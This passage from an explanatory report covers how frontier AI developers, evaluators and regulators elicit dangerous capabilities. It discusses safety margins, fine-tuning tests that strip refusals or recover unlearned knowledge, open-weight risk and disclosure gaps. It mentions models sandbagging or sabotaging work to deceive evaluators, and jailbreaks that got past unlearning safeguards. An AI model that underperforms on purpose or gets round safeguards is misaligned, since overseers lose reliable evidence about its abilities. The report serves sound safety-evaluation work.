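A test team that only matches the attackers has therefore shown very little. Even if the team has a tenfold advantage, the attackers could still have a one-in-four chance of success, which may be acceptable for a phishing email but surely isn't for a pandemic virus. To reach a hundredfold advantage, the developer could pay for 100,000 attempts or find evaluators ten times as effective.

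The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that the advantage carries over from the control to the new model, and that evaluators and attackers use the same computing power per attempt. If the evaluators stop at 1 million tokens and an attacker can use 10 million, the evaluators' failed attempts are weaker evidence than the table suggests, and perhaps much weaker on hacking tasks.

Better methods need a separate margin. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) studied post-training enhancements, which include tools, better prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and estimated how much more training compute would have improved a model equally. If a model trained with compute $C$ performs as well with the enhancement as one trained with $C'$ does without it, the gain is $C'/C$. Most of the enhancements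 they surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. The fine-tuning these enhancements required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For GPT-4, whose training compute they estimated cost about $50 million, that would be less than $500,000.

UK AISI gives this as a range of five to twenty times, but the original figures are rough, and many are lower bounds. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors may have picked favourable benchmarks. Many enhancements helped with only one kind of task, and the gains from combining several probably don't multiply.

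To use the estimate, a developer needs to know how scores rise with training compute. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it scored 50% on some set of tasks, and scores in its family rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A fivefold increase then adds about 7 points, so a developer allowing for that much should accept a score of at most 43%. A twentyfold increase adds about 13 points, which lowers the limit to 37% and rules out a model that scores 40%. The developer should fit this line to the best scores after post-training, because *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that these rise much more consistently with compute than raw models' scores.

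How long a margin lasts depends on how fast methods improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements triple efficiency each year. At that pace, they would use up a fivefold margin in about 18 months and a twentyfold one in under three years. Repeated testing reduces the margin needed. In the example, a developer who tests every six months would need only about 2.4 points for new methods.

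Newer measurements are hard to compare with the figures from 2023, because they mostly report points on a benchmark. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software tasks with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot. The gain from outside scaffolding may be shrinking. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesises that developers now train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, so software that used to supply those skills adds less. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher at large token budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A developer could reasonably allow less for clever scaffolding than in 2023 and more for attackers who let the model work longer.

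### Should closed models have to pass fine-tuning tests?

Che and colleagues think a developer should care what happens when someone changes a model's weights, even if users can only send prompts. They compare testing for this to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. An evaluator can't try jailbreaks that don't exist yet, but can apply a stronger kind of attack now. In their unlearning experiments, prompts rarely worked better than fine-tuning. They saw the same tendency in nine models with refusal training, where the results of changing the weights also correlated with those of a private attack that works over several turns of conversation. This extends the result beyond unlearning, though nine models are too few to prove much.

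The history of RMU also supports this side. Anyone relying on the first failed searches would have wrongly thought the model safe from prompts, but a small amount of fine-tuning would have shown the risk. Fine-tuning also takes little computation. The tampering attacks in Che and colleagues' comparison used less than the leading prompt searches. A developer whose model passes a fine-tuning test has some protection against unknown prompts, and also if the model is stolen.

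Opponents can accept all of that and still object to the comparison with engineering, because overloading a bridge only adds more of its usual load, while fine-tuning changes the model itself. For half of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested, tampering recovered most of the lost score, while prompts recovered almost none. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that some of what fine-tuning brings out may be new.

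On this view, a developer who restricts a closed model because of such a test takes a useful tool away from biologists and security staff to prevent something no customer can do. Davidson and colleagues generally favour safety margins, but they allow that a smaller margin may be enough if the developer watches how people use the model and can cut off their access.

Both sides are weighing the same quantities. Let $p$ be the chance that somebody finds a working prompt before the developer can respond, $H$ the harm that would follow, and $C$ the benefit lost by restricting the model. Restricting it is worthwhile if

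$$pH > C.$$

Because $H$ is so large for help with a mass-casualty weapon, even a small $p$ may justify a restriction, though the same $p$ may not justify one for help with ordinary malware.

Researchers could estimate $p$ now using closed models from two or three years ago. They could fine-tune these models with the methods of that time, list the abilities that fine-tuning revealed but prompts from that time did not, and then try today's best prompts on the unmodified models. If today's prompts revealed 40 of 100 such abilities, the fine-tuning tests would have given a useful early warning. If they revealed only one, the tests would mostly have raised false alarms. Running the same fine-tuning on reference models would show how many of the abilities came from the training data. Only the developers have the weights needed for this experiment, and they also have the records that would show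 how many legitimate requests a restriction blocks.

For now, a developer who can bring out an ability only by fine-tuning should search much harder for prompts that produce it and protect the weights better, but should not assume that users can reach the ability. The case for relying on fine-tuning is stronger when the concern is that the model itself is underperforming, because it may then show the ability in use even if nobody finds the right prompt.

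### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its own models, so it doesn't come from opponents of openness.

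Tse and colleagues describe four groups of people who might misuse an open model, from ordinary users who download ready-made tools to organisations with resources like the developer's own. The groups can't be treated separately, because one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else. It would therefore be a mistake for evaluators to match their effort to the skill of a typical user. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model may count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. They add that the largest models need so much hardware to run and fine-tune that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

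Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst harm it could enable. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has expert staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who can't build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the team trained gpt-oss with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests brought its refusals close to zero, and with some tuning it kept its general ability.

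For biology, Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on specialist data and trained it to use a web browser. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of their tests and scored lower on the others. The two models scored about the same on outside tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk, so Wallace and colleagues found the result reassuring.

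Training for hacking made little difference. The model had never refused those tasks, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level exercises at least once would take 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for someone looking for flaws in a private copy of public software, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

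This is a far stronger test than counting refusals, but it may have underestimated what the model could do. The training data were limited, the scaffolding was simple, and nobody put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. On the other hand, the study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what people could already download, because the other open models in the comparison didn't get the same malicious fine-tuning.

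A clean result also becomes less reliable over time, while the weights stay available. Five years of improvement at a factor of three per year would multiply effective compute by 243. In the earlier example, that would raise the score by 24 points, so a model that becomes dangerous at 50% would have to score no more than about 26% at release. The real gain for one old model is probably smaller, because the estimate is informal and successive methods may overlap. But Clymer's remedy of testing again no longer works, because the developer can't withdraw the model or make anyone install a safer version. Later tests are useful only for warning defenders and informing decisions about the next release.

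Newer models may make an old one irrelevant before its margin runs out. That is a reason to consider marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to the tools people already have. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If each of ten releases scores two points higher than the one before, each increase looks small, but together they add 20 points.

Keeping a model closed does not contain its abilities permanently either. According to Hossain and colleagues, the best open models trail closed ones by only several months, so a dangerous ability in a closed model is an early sign of what people may soon be able to download. Abilities can also pass between models through their outputs. Davidson and colleagues describe a small model that improved greatly by training on answers from larger ones.

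Delaying the release of a model's weights holds up some safety research and keeps the model from hospitals or companies that can't send their data elsewhere. Still, a developer who is unsure about a test result can offer the model through an interface first, see what attackers manage to do with it, and publish the weights later. Tse and colleagues recommend a new evaluation whenever the form of release changes, because a clean result for the interface doesn't cover what people can do with the weights.

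## What developers, evaluators and regulators do

The most detailed official rules on elicitation come from the European Union. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways. The obligations began in August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them a year later, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting say they assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

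Companies also publish frameworks naming the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards and describing how the company will look for those abilities. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve developers with such policies.

### How hard developers must try

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Developers must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives them during the test, for instance by sandbagging. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. They must also test it with tools and scaffolding like those in the products that will contain it, so a company that plans to build a coding agent can't test the model only as a chatbot without tools.

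Requiring evaluators only to match the attackers' ability is a weak standard, because their failure to produce the behaviour shows very little. A developer can compensate by making many more attempts, but Appendix 3.2 doesn't require this.

The Code suggests that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. A team of five would work about 800 hours in that time. The Code's security rules describe the outside group that might attack a company's systems as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Ten people work about 10,000 hours in six months, so to match them the evaluators would have to achieve as much in one hour as the attackers do in twelve or thirteen. The comparison is rough, because the Code gives no such figures for people who misuse a model. The evaluators' advantage may well be that large, since the Code gives them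 the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its activations and gradients. But measuring the advantage requires a positive control, which the Code's appendix on evaluations doesn't call for.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a similar standard, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it remains the foundation of the company's approach. Under the framework, evaluators should come close to the full capability that an adversary in OpenAI's threat model could extract. They do this by using the most capable settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The effort should also depend on users' access to the model. For example, it could include fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights.

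Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that others "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than the company puts into assessing risk. To compensate, DeepMind uses scaffolding and extra computing power in its tests, and sets "alert thresholds" that should flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level. This works if the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level is larger than the improvement others could achieve, but the framework's description of these tests doesn't specify how large the gap should be. DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort than it does into eliciting AI research capabilities, so for these it may also judge a model by how much it speeds up the company's own work.

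The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July names no elicitation method in its main sections. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and to report every three to six months on its models' capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining danger. It says it can't yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It acknowledges that this flexibility has a drawback, because companies may disagree about what a good assessment looks like.

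For models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic wants its internal red team to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. This plan is easier to check because Anthropic can count what each side finds. It is close to the standard needed for chat access, although bounty hunters are an imperfect substitute for real attackers.

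The Code's standard also rises over time, because the Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice, beyond current best practice. A regulator therefore has to know which methods are newest. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who led the drafting warned that no one at its AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier. They asked for a team to do this and a safety unit of 100 people.

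Meeting the Code may also not be enough to make a model safe. METR based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, mainly on the Code, but says it does not believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### Which kinds of evidence the rules ask for

The Code's list of elicitation methods covers computing power per answer, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, prompts and fine-tuning, but it begins with "such as". The Code's glossary says that "including" introduces a minimum list, and it gives "such as" no special meaning, so fine-tuning is an example rather than a requirement. The developer of a closed model could argue that prompting a version without refusals already matches anything its users could do.

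The rules on safeguards, in Appendix 3.3, are stricter. The more a release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it, including under attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. The developer must also consider how likely the safeguard is to stop working later. If a company released a model because unlearning had suppressed its knowledge of biology, the unlearning would count as a safeguard. A low WMDP score would not be enough to show that the safeguard worked, and the company would probably have to try the kind of fine-tuning that restored such knowledge in the recovery experiments.

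OpenAI applied its own rule for open weights when Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to test the worst case before its release. Their tests fell short of the Preparedness Framework in one respect, since they used simple scaffolding and the framework calls for the best available.

The framework also specifies when OpenAI must test again. Releasing weights or letting customers fine-tune a model counts as a new deployment if the earlier reports no longer apply. A footnote adds that fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model that stayed below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This exemption is sensible if the original tests included fine-tuning. If they relied on prompts alone, harmless further training could bring back an ability that the tests had missed, and testers might not think to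 look for it.

UK AISI's checklist for its own staff focuses on how to run an experiment. Researchers should set a baseline, run a pilot study, make sure that test questions haven't leaked into the material they use to develop prompts, and fix gross failures before they score the model. The methods it describes leave the model's weights unchanged. They include better prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolding and having copies of a model criticise one another. Staff report unsuccessful experiments as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat them. When a behaviour doesn't appear in testing, these records also make that result easier to judge, because they show how many approaches failed to produce it. UK AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and expects its advice on the craft to change.

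Many developers begin with something much cheaper. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common types of assessment:

- A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that the developer already considers safe.
- A bottleneck assessment tests a particular skill that attackers are thought to lack, such as laboratory technique.
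- A threat simulation has people work through a large part of a realistic attack, with and without the model, and measures how much it helps them.

The Forum considers relative assessments usually sufficient for models behind the frontier, and recommends the more expensive types of assessment when the comparison is inconclusive. It lists WMDP among the benchmarks for these comparisons.

Comparing two models helps because weak elicitation may lower both scores by the same amount, but only if the prompts suit both models equally well. The Forum recommends consistent prompting, but Sadjoli and colleagues found that using the same prompt for every model underrated some much more than others. Comparisons are least reliable after unlearning. For example, the RMU-treated Zephyr-7B would look much safer than the original until somebody fine-tuned it.

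The Code contains a similar shortcut. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on quick benchmarks. A safe reference model is one whose risks the developer has already found acceptable, or one that was on the market before the Code. The term is unrelated to the reference models of unlearning research. The developer must also leave a margin for measurement error and know of no other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. For a model that has been through unlearning, safety would depend almost entirely on how honestly the developer applied that last condition.

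### When tests can't rule an ability out

OpenAI regards the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolding and other methods keep improving. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets American and European law. The *Framework* says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

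OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as "High" in hacking and in biological and chemical risk. A month later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and advice from experts.

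A model is at the critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't need to show that Astra could do all this. If it had waited for proof, it might have spent weeks on elicitation while Astra remained under weaker protection.

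The rule still leaves open how good a test must be to show that a model can't do something. OpenAI says that some evaluations can show this, presumably because a model that fails at a necessary step can't complete the whole task. But a low score on that step is only a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI adds safety margins, which it doesn't quantify, and makes an overall judgement. Its rule helps when evaluators know that their evidence is weak, but not when a model looks clearly incapable because everyone has under-elicited it.

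Anthropic handled similar doubts differently. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, according to its history of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It also admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, rather than treating the threshold as crossed. The policy required a case about misalignment risks only for models that had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic met part of a requirement that, by its own determination, did not apply.

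Two weeks later Anthropic replaced that policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the first version had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In the current version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't promise to follow those recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

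The recommendations include making a "strong argument" that risks are low. For models that might sabotage important work, Anthropic expects the first such arguments to rely heavily on limits to what the models can do. When the threat is the model itself, evaluators find claims about such limits the hardest to justify.

### What outside evaluators can reach

A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result, so the Code normally requires independent evaluators as well. A developer can go without them if its model is similar to ones already considered safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. OpenAI's framework is looser, and provides for outside tests of capabilities when the company thinks a deployment warrants them and they are "available and feasible".

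Anthropic's policy requires at least one outside review of a report if the model it covers has reached the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer sees a nearly complete report and publishes comments on it. Reviewers can find a poor argument by checking the report's reasoning, but they would have to test the model themselves to find an ability that the company's tests missed.

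The Code asks for "adequate" access without saying exactly what that means for each model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels. They match each to one of the Code's standards for good practice. The last column shows which of the four kinds of evidence each level makes possible:

| Level | What evaluators get | Standard in the Code | Suitable for | Possible evidence |
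|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, little information | Best practice | Minor updates, low-risk models | Ordinary prompts, and searches that use only the answers |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as token probabilities or activations, and substantial information | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability | Also exact probabilities of chosen answers, and some reading of internal states |
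| AL3 | Full access, including gradients and fine-tuning, and comprehensive information | More innovative processes | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result | All four kinds |

Even AL1 can be useful if the developer supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse and lets evaluators read its written reasoning, which may show whether a poor answer came from inability or reluctance. At AL2, evaluators can use token probabilities to avoid much of the sampling needed for rare answers.

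Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning at the top level, beyond what they consider the state of the art for outsiders. The Code lists fine-tuning among the methods of state-of-the-art elicitation. If both readings are right, a developer's own staff may run the test that best exposes suppressed knowledge, while the outsiders who check their work can't.

Evaluators often have less time than the Code suggests. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A skilled team can run prepared benchmarks in that time, but it can hardly design a new search tailored to the model, find out why the search failed and try again, which is what it took to get past RMU.

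Developers have reasons to be careful about giving outside evaluators access. An evaluator could leak a way around the safeguards, work out details of a model's design from its token probabilities, or misuse a version that never refuses. Supervising evaluators also takes time from staff who are busy with a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, records of everything an evaluator does, and a single person to coordinate the work. Evaluators can also test a model's internals through a controlled interface without holding a copy of the weights, although some more advanced tools for this are still too slow or awkward for very large models.

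### What published results leave out

A reader can judge a test that found no sign of a behaviour only if the report describes how testers tried to elicit it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in some tests on biological and other weapons. Such details help a reader see whether a low score came from allowing the model too few tokens or attempts.

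Anthropic reported in 2024 that some evaluations in the first year of its policy had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low and began to track such gaps systematically. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late to improve the elicitation, and afterwards extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush.

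A third finding was that the evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer for scaling mentioned in the policy. Anthropic said its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

Commentators have also criticised the frameworks as vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability evaluations. OpenAI's framework refers readers to the system cards that accompany each release. These have improved in at least one way, because in an earlier version of the GPT-5.6 card OpenAI replaced single scores with curves that show how performance changes with the amount of reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues had recommended much the same for token budgets.

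Academic researchers tend to test models behind the frontier, but the size of the lag is uncertain. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated a language model. It measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best available at the time, using an index on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, somewhat more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. But most papers don't say when the tests took place, so many of the dates are estimates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

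The figures on disclosure matter more for judging a clean result. Only 18.4% of the full papers examined gave the date of the tests. Where the model had a reasoning mode, 21.2% of the full papers and 2.2% of the abstracts stated whether it was on. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI can't diagnose some disease may be unable to find out whether the researchers tested a strong model with reasoning and tools or a cheap one without either.

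Small losses from poor elicitation can compound. If nine separate choices, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning mode, each preserve 95% of a model's performance, together they preserve $0.95^9$, or 63%. At 90% each, only 39% remains. These figures hold only if the losses are independent, and in practice good tools may make up for a poor prompt. In a worked example with published scores, Gringras and Salahshoor arrive at 12%, but they point out that four of its steps also involve a change of model, so poor elicitation alone can't account for that figure.

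They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting which model researchers tested and how, and they want journals and funders to require it. Their audit doesn't show that any particular paper reached a wrong conclusion, because they didn't repeat the experiments with better models or settings. With a completed checklist, someone repeating the experiments would at least know what to change.
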